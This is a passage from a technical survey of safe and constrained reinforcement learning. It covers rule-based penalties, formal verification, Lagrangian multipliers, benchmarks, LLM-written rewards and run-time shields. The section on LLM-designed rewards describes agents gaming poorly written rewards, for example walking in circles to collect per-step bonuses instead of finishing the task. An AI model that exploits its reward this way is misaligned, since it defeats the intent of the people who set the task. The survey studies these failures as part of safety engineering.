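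The available penalties were enough for the three Turtlebot rules. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 100 agents with each method. With plain PPO, the robots broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode. With the rules in training, violations almost disappeared, and the average success rate was about 95% instead of 87%. The robots that followed the rules may have succeeded more often because those that turned back and forth ran out of time. However, the researchers also mention that plain training produced some agents with about 95% success, so adding the rules may make good agents more common without making the best ones better.

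### What verification added

The researchers then took 60 policies from each method, all with success rates of at least 85%, and used Marabou to check each policy against each rule. Each query could run for up to 36 hours.

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to hold | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | Plain | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No back-and-forth turns | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
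| No turns above 180° | Plain | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| No turns above 180° | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Plain | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No turning when clear | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Marabou couldn't prove any rule for any of the policies trained without the rules, but it proved 113 of the 180 properties for the 60 policies trained with them. Back-and-forth turns almost disappeared from the simulated runs, but 22 of the 60 rule-trained policies could still make one for some combination of readings. An engineer who relied on the simulated runs would probably have accepted all 60.

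The table doesn't show how many policies satisfied all three rules. At most 34 were proved to do so, because only 34 were proved to satisfy the third. None of the rules covers collisions, which the robot learned to avoid only through its reward. The paper's introduction describes the verified agents as safe to deploy in any environment, but these proofs don't support so broad a claim, and the paper's own list of limitations includes the lack of a safety guarantee.

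The back-and-forth rule may be hard to learn because the network can't see what the robot did last. A policy without memory obeys the rule only if it never turns right on any readings that could follow one of its left turns, and vice versa. *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, a 2025 version of the study by Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, acknowledges that rules about past actions can violate the assumption behind the Markov decision process, and leaves the problem to future work. Adding the last action to the inputs would be an obvious thing to try for this rule, though a rule that counts turns would also need the count.

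The 2025 version also describes a policy with zero cost as "almost impossible" to train, so it explicitly treats the cost limit as a budget. Dividing the limit by the number of steps gives a cap on the violation rate. Such a cap suits wasted turns, which are tolerable if rare.

### When engineers can recognise a fault but not define it

All these experiments start from a rule that somebody has already written. Engineers may instead watch an agent do something wrong without being able to say exactly when it is wrong. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, propose a method for this case:

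1. Record the states and actions of a trained agent, and have an expert label each pair as good or bad.
2. Train a decision tree to tell the bad pairs from the good ones.
3. Read the tree, and correct it if necessary.
4. Train the agent again, with a worse reward whenever the tree flags an action as bad.

Engineers choose which quantities the tree can test, such as the difference between two consecutive measurements or the average of several. The penalty multiplies a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1 and divides a negative reward by the same number. With 0.5, for example, a reward of 10 becomes 5 and a reward of −4 becomes −8. A reward of zero doesn't change, and the agent may still prefer a bad action that earns a large reward, so the strength of the penalty depends on the task's reward.

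Carmel and Katz tried the method on three agents. Aurora sometimes lowered its sending rate although the network was almost idle. An agent that controls the traffic lights at a junction sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while cars queued in others. In Snake, a game in which a growing snake has to collect apples, the agent sometimes turned away from an apple it was heading towards, although no obstacle was nearby.

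| Agent | Fall in the share of bad actions | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | about 60% | None, or a gain | up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | 89.4% | Gain | about 11% per episode |
| Snake | about 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% |

The traffic-light agent also needed 30 to 40 more training iterations with the strongest penalties. The researchers trained only three to five agents per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gains in reward are plausible because the labelled actions were mostly bad for the task itself. A rule that protects somebody else, such as Aurora's limit on rate increases, is more likely to reduce the agent's reward.

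The experiments did not really test the method's intended use, because Carmel and Katz labelled the actions by written criteria instead of asking an expert to judge each one. For Aurora, they labelled an action bad if it lowered the sending rate when latency was very low and ten recent values of the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets received) were all below 1.2. The tree classified actions as bad if they lowered the rate while certain of these values were below about 1.195 or 1.2, which is most of the rule that produced its labels. Its accuracy was above 99.5%. Human labels would contain mistakes and disagreements, and nobody would have a written rule to compare the tree with. Carmel and Katz plan a double-blind trial of both the labelling and the reading of trees.

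Carmel and Katz also found that a tree's readability depends heavily on the questions allowed at its nodes. For the traffic lights, a tree with suitable questions had a depth of 10. When they used the questions designed for Snake, the depth rose to 20, and the tree was harder to interpret and slightly less accurate. Their tree for the traffic lights had 511 nodes, compared with 3,139 for a VIPER tree, but VIPER's tree chooses every action, while theirs only identifies bad actions.

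### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward as a program, so engineers can describe a requirement in English and have a model write the reward for it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how this goes wrong in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and asked for a Python function that adds rewards along the way, then trained agents with PPO. Most tasks were set in small grid worlds that otherwise reward the agent only at the end.

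A recurring mistake was to reward something the agent could do endlessly. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, with a success rate of about 5%. As with the naive bonus for approaching a goal, the agent could get more reward by repeating the action than by finishing the task.

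The other common failure was a misunderstanding of the program that runs the environment. Some functions used the wrong numbers for the actions, and others relied on information that wasn't available. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to make a difference.

In a second version of the method, the language model could revise its function up to three times. Each time, it received the results of a short training run, a list of common mistakes, and warnings about the likely problem. The table shows average success rates over ten seeds.

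| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a great deal on the first two tasks, but on the other two, agents did best with no added reward. In DoorKey, the choice of function mattered far more than random variation between training runs. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across ten functions, but 0.3 points when ten agents trained with the same function.

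Much of the improvement came from the list of common mistakes rather than the warnings. Revised functions reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor without either, and 87.6% and 70.7% with the list alone. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a complete description of the environment from the start. The functions they evaluated no longer contained errors from misreading the interface, and Claude Opus 5's first attempts reached 91.1% and 84.2%. Revision raised both figures to 99.9%, but none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

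The warnings could also do harm. The program flagged the reward as possibly faulty whenever the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the measured success rate was always zero. The program raised a false alarm after every run on these tasks, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

In the grid worlds, a program could detect a bad reward by counting successes. There is no similar check for a penalty that represents a requirement. If a language model wrote Aurora's rule and misnumbered the actions, the agent might learn to avoid rate decreases and still achieve high throughput, so measuring throughput might not reveal the mistake. Engineers would have to check the rule itself, for instance by running it on action sequences with known answers.

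### What a readable rule makes transparent

Yerushalmi and colleagues argue that scenario rules document and explain an agent's behaviour. In the abstract of *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (2023), a longer version of the Aurora study, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues call the resulting agents "more transparent and hence more maintainable". That description fits the rules, but the agent is still a neural network that nobody can read.

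The published code for the Aurora rule is readable enough that a programmer can find a mistake in it in a few minutes. The text forbids a third increase in a row, but the code checks its counter before adding the latest increase, so it starts blocking at the fourth. Running the table above through the code exposes the error at step 3.

The Turtlebot code has a less obvious problem. After a left turn, the back-and-forth rule adds "right" to a list of blocked actions, and it clears the list only when the robot moves forward. An ordinary scenario program would prevent the blocked right turn, but in training the robot can still make it, and the rule then adds "left" to the list as well. A robot that turns left once and then right three times is therefore penalized for three violations, although it changed direction only once. The researchers may have intended this.

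The back-and-forth rule describes the behavior the engineers wanted, but training with it did not always produce that behavior. The verification table shows that the rule is wrong as a description of 22 of the 60 rule-trained policies.

Using written rules in training only partly simplifies maintenance. Changing "three" to "four" in Aurora's rule takes one edit, but the network must then be retrained to reflect it, and the first training took 40,000 epochs. If the same rule is used to check a trained agent's actions at run time, an edit takes effect immediately. The strongest practical argument for written rules in training may be that they state a requirement precisely enough for a verifier to test.

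### More rules and other research groups

Corsi and colleagues tested at most three rules at once, and the 2025 version still lists larger sets as future work. Larger sets may be difficult because their method of setting multipliers limits the penalties for all violations to a total of 1. With three equally weighted rules, each penalty can be as high as 1/3, but with 30 such rules, each can be at most 1/30. A rule that needs a penalty of 0.1 could therefore work in the small set and fail in the large one.

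Rules can also leave an agent with no acceptable action. Suppose engineers combined the two Aurora requirements, that the agent never increase its rate three times in a row and never decrease it on an idle network. After two increases on an idle network, the agent could only keep its rate unchanged. If the engineers then added a rule against leaving bandwidth unused, every action would break a rule. Traffic law handles such conflicts with exceptions. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) describes a driving agent whose reward comes from a set of rules with exceptions, such as a rule that the car must not cross a solid line unless an obstacle blocks its lane.

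*MetaAct* (2026) tested much larger sets, though with language-model agents and with rules that block actions at run time. About 33 rules could always run together as a program, but the share of actions they blocked rose from 34.7% with an agent's own rules to 44.6% with a large compatible set, and to 51.2% when the rules covered overlapping situations. With overlapping rules, the agent lost more than half of its actions in 36.7% of episodes. In training, this would be like penalizing an agent for about half of its actions, which would probably make the main task hard to learn.

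*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) trained controllers for tasks made up of several subtasks. Large penalties for breaking a constraint made training slower and unstable, much as in the Aurora experiment. Controllers that followed the constraints throughout training learned faster and committed no violations. Imposing the constraints only after training also prevented violations, but it reduced performance and caused new failures because the controllers had never learned to work within the constraints.

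Removing forbidden actions during training avoids the choice of a penalty altogether. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this approach ended with fewer violations than Lagrangian training. It has a drawback that *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) explains for Reinforce. For each step, that algorithm adjusts the network according to

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s)\, G$$

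where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the chosen action and $G$ is the return. If the rules leave only one action, its probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the network learns nothing from that step. A penalty, by contrast, lets the agent make the mistake and learn from it.

In that study, a program derived new rules every 50 episodes from what the agent had done under the old ones. This made the problem worse because the rules tended to reinforce themselves. In seven of eight training runs, the agent explored a narrower range of states than it did without the rules. Rules written by engineers don't reinforce themselves, but a network that never had to choose between a permitted and a forbidden action may choose badly once the rules are removed.

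## Experiments comparing penalties, cost limits and action correction

Separate studies rarely show which way of imposing a requirement works best, because they differ in task, network and training time. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) keeps all three the same and changes only how one comfort requirement is imposed when training a heating and cooling controller.

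### Three ways to keep rooms comfortable

The task comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 competition in which a single policy has to control simulated buildings it has never seen. Every five minutes, the controller reads the temperature in each zone of the building and sets the airflow and heating there. The reward for each step is

$$r = -(0.6\,c + 0.2\,e + 0.2\,q)$$

where $e$ is energy cost, $q$ is carbon emissions and $c$ is comfort loss, which grows as the temperature of an occupied zone moves outside its comfort band. The requirement is that every zone stays within its band.

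With the fixed penalty, PPO trains on this reward as it stands. The second version is Lagrangian training, which multiplies the comfort term by an adjustable $\lambda$. It starts at 1, and after each round of training the program changes it to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 20\,(\bar c - 0.0003)$$

within the range from 0 to 100. Here $\bar c$ is the average of $0.6\,c$ over the round and 0.0003 is its limit, so an average of 0.0213 raises $\lambda$ by 0.42.

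The third version, projection, corrects the action itself. It uses a simple physical model to predict a zone's next temperature:

$$T' = \frac{T + d + \gamma\,(G\,T_s + H)}{1 + \gamma G}$$

$T$ is the present temperature, $d$ the drift caused by sun, people and walls, $G$ the airflow, $T_s$ the temperature of the supplied air, $H$ the added heat, and $\gamma$ the zone's responsiveness. Suppose a zone at 20.8°C has to reach 21°C, with $d = -0.1$, $T_s = 15$ and $\gamma G = 0.05$. If the policy chooses $\gamma H = 0.3$, the model predicts 20.7°C, which is too cold. With $\gamma H = 0.6$, it predicts 21°C. The program replaces the policy's choice with the closest combination of airflow and heat that the model predicts to be acceptable. If there is none, the program applies the policy's choice unchanged. Because the model predicts only one step ahead, projection can't stop the building from drifting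 into a state where no action keeps it comfortable.

### Energy and comfort

The researchers trained the policies on six scenarios and tested them on the first seven days of four others, in Atlanta, Phoenix, Fairbanks and Denver. The table gives losses per step in thousandths. The total consists of comfort, energy and carbon losses.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty: total | comfort | Multiplier: total | comfort | Projection: total | comfort |
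|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 0.14 |
| 150,000 | 68.8 | 11.3 | 67.1 | 8.7 | 54.0 | 0.12 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 | 43.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 | 40.0 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the first test onwards, but its energy and carbon losses rose by over 40% between the last two rows. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but one possibility is that PPO credits the action the policy chose, although the building received the corrected one.

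After three million steps, the policies trained with a fixed penalty and with a multiplier had almost the same energy and carbon losses (25.9 and 26.4), but the fixed penalty led to 13 times the comfort loss. Even with the multiplier, the final comfort loss was more than five times the limit, which is 0.3 in the table's units. During training, the comfort loss fell below the limit only in rounds when the building was almost empty, so the multiplier kept rising, to 61 in one run and 50 in the other.

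The first three rows average three random seeds, and the last two average two runs. At 400,000 steps, the total loss with projection ranged from 33 to 52 across seeds, so the ranking there could easily be due to chance. At three million steps, the multiplier runs ended at 21 and 35 and the projection runs at 58 and 56, which is a clear gap, though two runs per method are few.

### Why a large enough penalty still failed

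In theory, the fixed penalty should have worked, chance and small samples aside. Chen and colleagues used model predictive control to find out how large a penalty the requirement needs. This method has no learned policy and uses the physical model to calculate the cheapest action at each step. One version rules out actions that the model predicts will lead to conditions outside the comfort band, and another only penalises them.

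When the researchers lowered the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 (in the controller's own units), comfort loss rose by 0.00147 and the weighted energy and carbon losses fell by 0.00022. Each unit of added comfort loss reduced the energy and carbon losses by about 0.15 units. Economists call this ratio the requirement's shadow price (0.171 in the two-route example). The competition's reward gives comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times the shadow price, so the best policy under the fixed penalty keeps the rooms comfortable, but PPO didn't find it. The researchers suspect that a single cold room is hard to detect in one reward shared by all zones, and that a growing multiplier amplifies the signal.

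The shadow price also varies between buildings. A penalty of 10,000 was the best choice on the training buildings, but it scored 3.9% worse than the strict version on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A penalty of 3,000 was 7.5% worse than the strict version on the training buildings and almost five times as bad on the new ones. This is a practical example of the theorem that one reward may not work in several environments.

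Chen and colleagues conclude that a strict constraint is better when meeting the requirement is worth more than its shadow price and a model can translate the requirement into a set of allowed actions. Otherwise, they prefer a penalty, which also works better when the requirement is temporarily impossible to meet, such as while a cold building warms up in the morning. Among the learned policies, projection suits engineers who can't accept discomfort early in training, while the multiplier gave the lowest final loss.

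The strict model-based controller did far better than any of them, scoring 0.0119 (lower is better) on the competition's hidden test buildings, compared with 0.0354 for the multiplier, 0.0499 for projection and 0.0585 for the fixed penalty, all after 1.2 million steps. Engineers with a model good enough for projection should therefore check whether they need a learned policy. The study used only one simulator, and hand-written rules handled slow effects such as lowering the temperature overnight.

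### Safety Gym and what its cost counts

Most comparisons of constrained training use benchmarks derived from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach places, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Its paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, set the usual limit, an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

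The cost is 1 for every step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so it measures time spent in unsafe contact. Leaning against one fragile vase for 25 steps adds the same cost as touching a different vase on each of 25 steps, and a step spent hitting a moving object adds no more than a step spent in a marked area on the floor. A policy can meet the cost limit while in unsafe contact 2.5% of the time.

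Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, on 18 tasks with three seeds each. Compared with plain PPO, it averaged 2.6% of the excess over the cost limit but only 24% of the return. With a four-legged robot called Doggo, the excess was similarly small, but the average return was zero.

### Multipliers that overshoot

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark, and recent papers use this version to test remedies for oscillation like that in the two-route example. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots.

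Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied a remedy from control engineering, adding one term that responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces their method with a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances, though all its tests were in simulation.

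Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the ordinary multiplier and added a correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit. If $g$ is the excess, the policy trains with the penalty

$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert \nabla g \rVert$ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the network's weights, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and an excess of 5, the correction is 1.5 if this sensitivity is 1, but only 0.015 if it is 10. The method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), thus pushes gently where a strong push would overshoot.

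The experiments compared 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows results for five of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds. "PID" is PPO with Stooke and colleagues' remedy.

| Task | CSPO: return | cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return | cost | PID: return | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 ± 0.8 | 23.7 ± 0.4 | 21.8 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 25.1 ± 3.7 |
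| CarButton | 0.70 ± 0.32 | 23.4 ± 0.8 | 0.52 ± 0.40 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | −1.36 ± 0.23 | 32.7 ± 4.9 |
| Ant | 3,232 ± 85 | 24.5 ± 0.3 | 3,134 ± 92 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 3,190 ± 69 | 25.3 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper | 1,692 ± 70 | 7.1 ± 6.1 | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 1,579 ± 352 | 21.4 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 ± 416 | 15.5 ± 4.1 | 1,841 ± 447 | 24.6 ± 3.6 | 2,798 ± 380 | 24.2 ± 0.4 |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks and usually had the best return among the methods that did, but on HalfCheetah the PID method had a much higher return while staying within the limit. On PointGoal, the older remedy's return was less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's.

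A policy can finish training within its cost limit after exceeding it many times. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian went over the limit 112 times in training and took about seven rounds to recover each time, compared with 66 times and three rounds for CSPO. On PointButton, CSPO again recovered sooner but went over the limit more often (104 times against 83). PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. Too high a value often made the policy overcautious, and too low a value could lead to long violations.

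Some newer methods train a second network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can worsen the oscillation, partly because the second network may also penalise safe places next to a hazard.

### Averages that hide bad runs

The costs in the CSPO table are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. A few odd results therefore affect the comparison of methods less, but the highest quarter matters most for a safety requirement.

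*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) also reports the share of episodes without any violation. It compares 11 methods on seven tasks, with the cost limit set to zero. The paper's own method, also called SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve 75% of the largest cost reduction available in one small step and uses the rest of the step to raise the return. The table shows some results for the harder version of PointGoal, with standard deviations over five seeds. TRPO is related to PPO. CPO and CUP adjust each update to keep the predicted cost within the limit.

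| Method | Episodes without violations | Return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% ± 9 | 7.2 ± 2.8 | 110 ± 28 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% ± 13 | 2.8 ± 2.2 | 42 ± 18 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% ± 7 | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 18 ± 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% ± 6 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 17 ± 9 |
| CPO | 86% ± 5 | −1.5 ± 0.5 | 9.3 ± 8.0 |

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25. But 68% of its episodes had no cost, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56.

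The two safest methods in the table hardly did the task. Robots in this task earn reward for moving towards the goal, so CPO's negative return means its robots tended to end up farther away. A limit of zero encourages this in Lagrangian training because the cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can only rise. Raising the limit to 15 didn't solve the problem. On the easier tasks, the other methods became much less safe without earning much more, and on the harder ones they earned slightly more but became less safe.

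The random seed can matter more than the choice of method. On the Hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian avoided violations in an average of 60% of episodes across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Three policies that almost never broke the rule and two that almost always did would produce about these figures. An engineer would deploy one of the five policies, none of which behaved like the average.

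Benchmarks like these can rank training methods on shared tasks at a given limit, though a different limit may change the ranking. They can't certify a particular policy. Wagner and colleagues calculated each figure from the last 50 training episodes, while the policy was still changing. Even 50 episodes without a violation from one fixed policy would leave a violation rate of up to 5.8% possible, and that bound would apply only to episodes of the same kind. The researchers recommend adding safeguards at run time.

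### When normalising the reward changes the penalty

GRPO, a training algorithm widely used for language models, can distort a multiplier without anyone noticing. It runs the policy several times from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on whether the program combines reward and cost before or after this normalization.

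Suppose all eight attempts in a group reach the goal and one of them touches lava. If the program subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and then normalises, the bad attempt scores −2.65 and the others 0.38, whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. If the program normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them, the bad attempt scores $-2.65\lambda$, so $\lambda$ still controls the size of the penalty.

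The researchers tested both orders on a 10 × 10 grid with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running the battery low. Over five seeds, combining before normalising pushed both violation rates almost to zero early in training, and the agents reached the goal less reliably. With separate normalisation, violation rates rose towards the limit and the agents did better at the task.

Combining first can also make a penalty too weak. On a driving benchmark, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to follow each of three rules in 99% of cases. The table shows the results in ordinary test scenes.

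| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Correct direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Overall score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 |
| GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| GRPO, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

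The overall score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a rule. Using it directly as the reward made the policy worse than before, probably because a zero doesn't show which rule the car broke or how well it drove otherwise. The three methods with limits did better, but only one of their nine figures reached 99%. In harder scenes that started from disturbed positions, separately normalised GRPO reached only 83.0% to 89.7%. For driving, Girgis and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report the spread across seeds.

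### Making the task itself a constraint

A policy can't meet its constraints by doing little if completing the task is one of them. For school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. With a seven-billion-parameter model, GRPO that normalised the reward and constraint separately gave 88.7% correct answers, with an average length of 257 tokens. Combining the two before normalising made answers less than half as long, but only 73.1% were correct.

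*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward entirely with constraints. The robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, must stand up from arbitrary positions. The constraints require its joints to end within 0.001 radians or metres of the target pose and its body to end up level. They also forbid falling over, hitting the floor and swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so training sets the weights that engineers would otherwise tune by hand.

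The policy learned to stand up in simulation and then did so on the real robot without further training. Policies trained with five hand-designed rewards all failed to reach the target pose. The researchers don't claim that no reward would work, and a determined engineer might try many more than five.

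## Shields that block actions at run time

Training with penalties, cost limits or written rules usually makes violations rarer but does not guarantee that the resulting policy will avoid them. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that could lead to a violation. Choosing which actions to block is hard because an action that is harmless now can make a violation inevitable later.

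In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took shields from earlier work on other automatic controllers and adapted them to learning agents. They compute the shield before training, using a temporal-logic safety specification and a simplified model of the environment.

### Working backwards from a collision

The calculation finds the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation:

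1. Start with all states that don't themselves break the rule.
2. Remove every state that has no action certain to lead to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The shield then allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the remaining set.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall. Its state is $(d, v)$, where $d$ is the number of free cells ahead and $v$ is its speed, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step the vehicle changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. It hits the wall if the new speed is greater than $d$.

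At $(0, 2)$ the vehicle can slow down only to 1, so it hits the wall. The first pass removes this state. In every other state, the vehicle can avoid the wall. At $(0, 1)$, for example, the vehicle can stop, and at $(1, 2)$ it can slow down to 1 and reach $(0, 1)$. The second pass therefore removes nothing. The table shows the new speeds that the shield allows.

| Free cells | Speed 0 now | Speed 1 now | Speed 2 now |
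|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none (removed) |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

At $(2, 1)$ the shield forbids speeding up. Speeding up would not cause a collision in that step, but it would take the vehicle to $(0, 2)$, where a collision is inevitable.

With a top speed of 3, the calculation needs another pass. The first pass removes $(0, 2)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$. The second removes $(2, 3)$, because braking from there leads to $(0, 2)$. In general, a vehicle at speed $v$ needs $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ free cells to stop, and the passes compute this stopping distance without using the formula.

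Most environments also change on their own. Alshiekh and colleagues model this as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible move. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The agent is free to learn everything else, such as which water level saves the most energy.

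### Why the policy can stay opaque

As in the single-step proofs described earlier, an agent that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Here the shield keeps it there whatever action the policy proposes, so the network can have 483 parameters or billions, and it can even be untrained. Engineers have to check the model and the shield but not the network's weights. The guarantee applies to the policy only when it runs with the shield.

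Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield blocks no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove.

The guarantee depends on three premises:

- **The model is correct.** If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, the tank can overflow with the shield switched on. The proof covers only environments that behave as the model allows.
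- **The specification is correct.** A shield against hitting walls doesn't protect people unless the engineers include them.
- **The sensors are accurate.** If the vehicle is at $(2, 1)$ but its sensor reports three free cells, the shield allows it to speed up and it crashes one step later.

If the sensor is never wrong by more than one cell, engineers can subtract one from each reading before using the table, but they can't correct errors of unknown size this way. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. They also recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the agent ends up outside the safe set anyway.

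A shield of this kind doesn't make the agent complete its task, since the vehicle could stand still forever without breaking the rule. A shield can keep a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but making it fly there is harder, because the shield would have to determine when the drone has waited too long.

### Continuous speeds

Real vehicles don't move in whole cells, so engineers can't list all their states. In continuous control they use safety filters, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe as a counterpart to shields. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a vehicle that can brake at rate $b$, a natural choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

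$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 10 metres. If the wall is 15 metres away, $h$ is 5 metres.

The filter limits how fast $h$ can fall. In a version with separate time steps, the next state $x_{t+1}$ must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(x_t), \quad \text{with } 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $h$ may fall from 5 metres to 4 in one step but no further. If $h$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. When the policy proposes an action that would break this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it, much like the projection in the building study. The guarantee again requires an accurate model, and engineers must also find a function for which a suitable action always exists.

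### When avoiding all risk is too strict

Suppose the vehicle's brakes sometimes fail, leaving its speed unchanged. If the model allows a failure at any step, the brakes could fail every time, so no moving vehicle is safe. The calculation removes $(0, 1)$, then $(1, 1)$ and so on, until the shield only allows the vehicle to stand still.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that take probabilities into account. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues explain, engineers set a threshold for the risk of a violation. For each action, a program calculates this risk, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if the risk is above the threshold.

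If the brakes fail with probability 1% at each step, the risk at $(0, 1)$ is 1%. At $(1, 1)$ they would have to fail twice in a row, so the risk is 0.01%. At $(1, 2)$ the vehicle crashes immediately if the brakes fail and otherwise reaches $(0, 1)$, so the risk is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.99\%$. Continuing in this way gives the risk of speeding up from 1 to 2:

| Free cells before speeding up | Risk of a collision |
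|---|---|
| 3 | 1.99% |
| 4 | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.02% |

With a threshold of 1%, the vehicle may speed up with five free cells but not with four.

Könighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds for a simulated delivery drone that the wind could push off course with probability 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, close to a building. With a threshold of zero, it was overcautious, flying all the way round the building and earning less reward. With thresholds of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. It also learned faster and earned more than with no shield or a threshold of zero.

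### Small risks that add up

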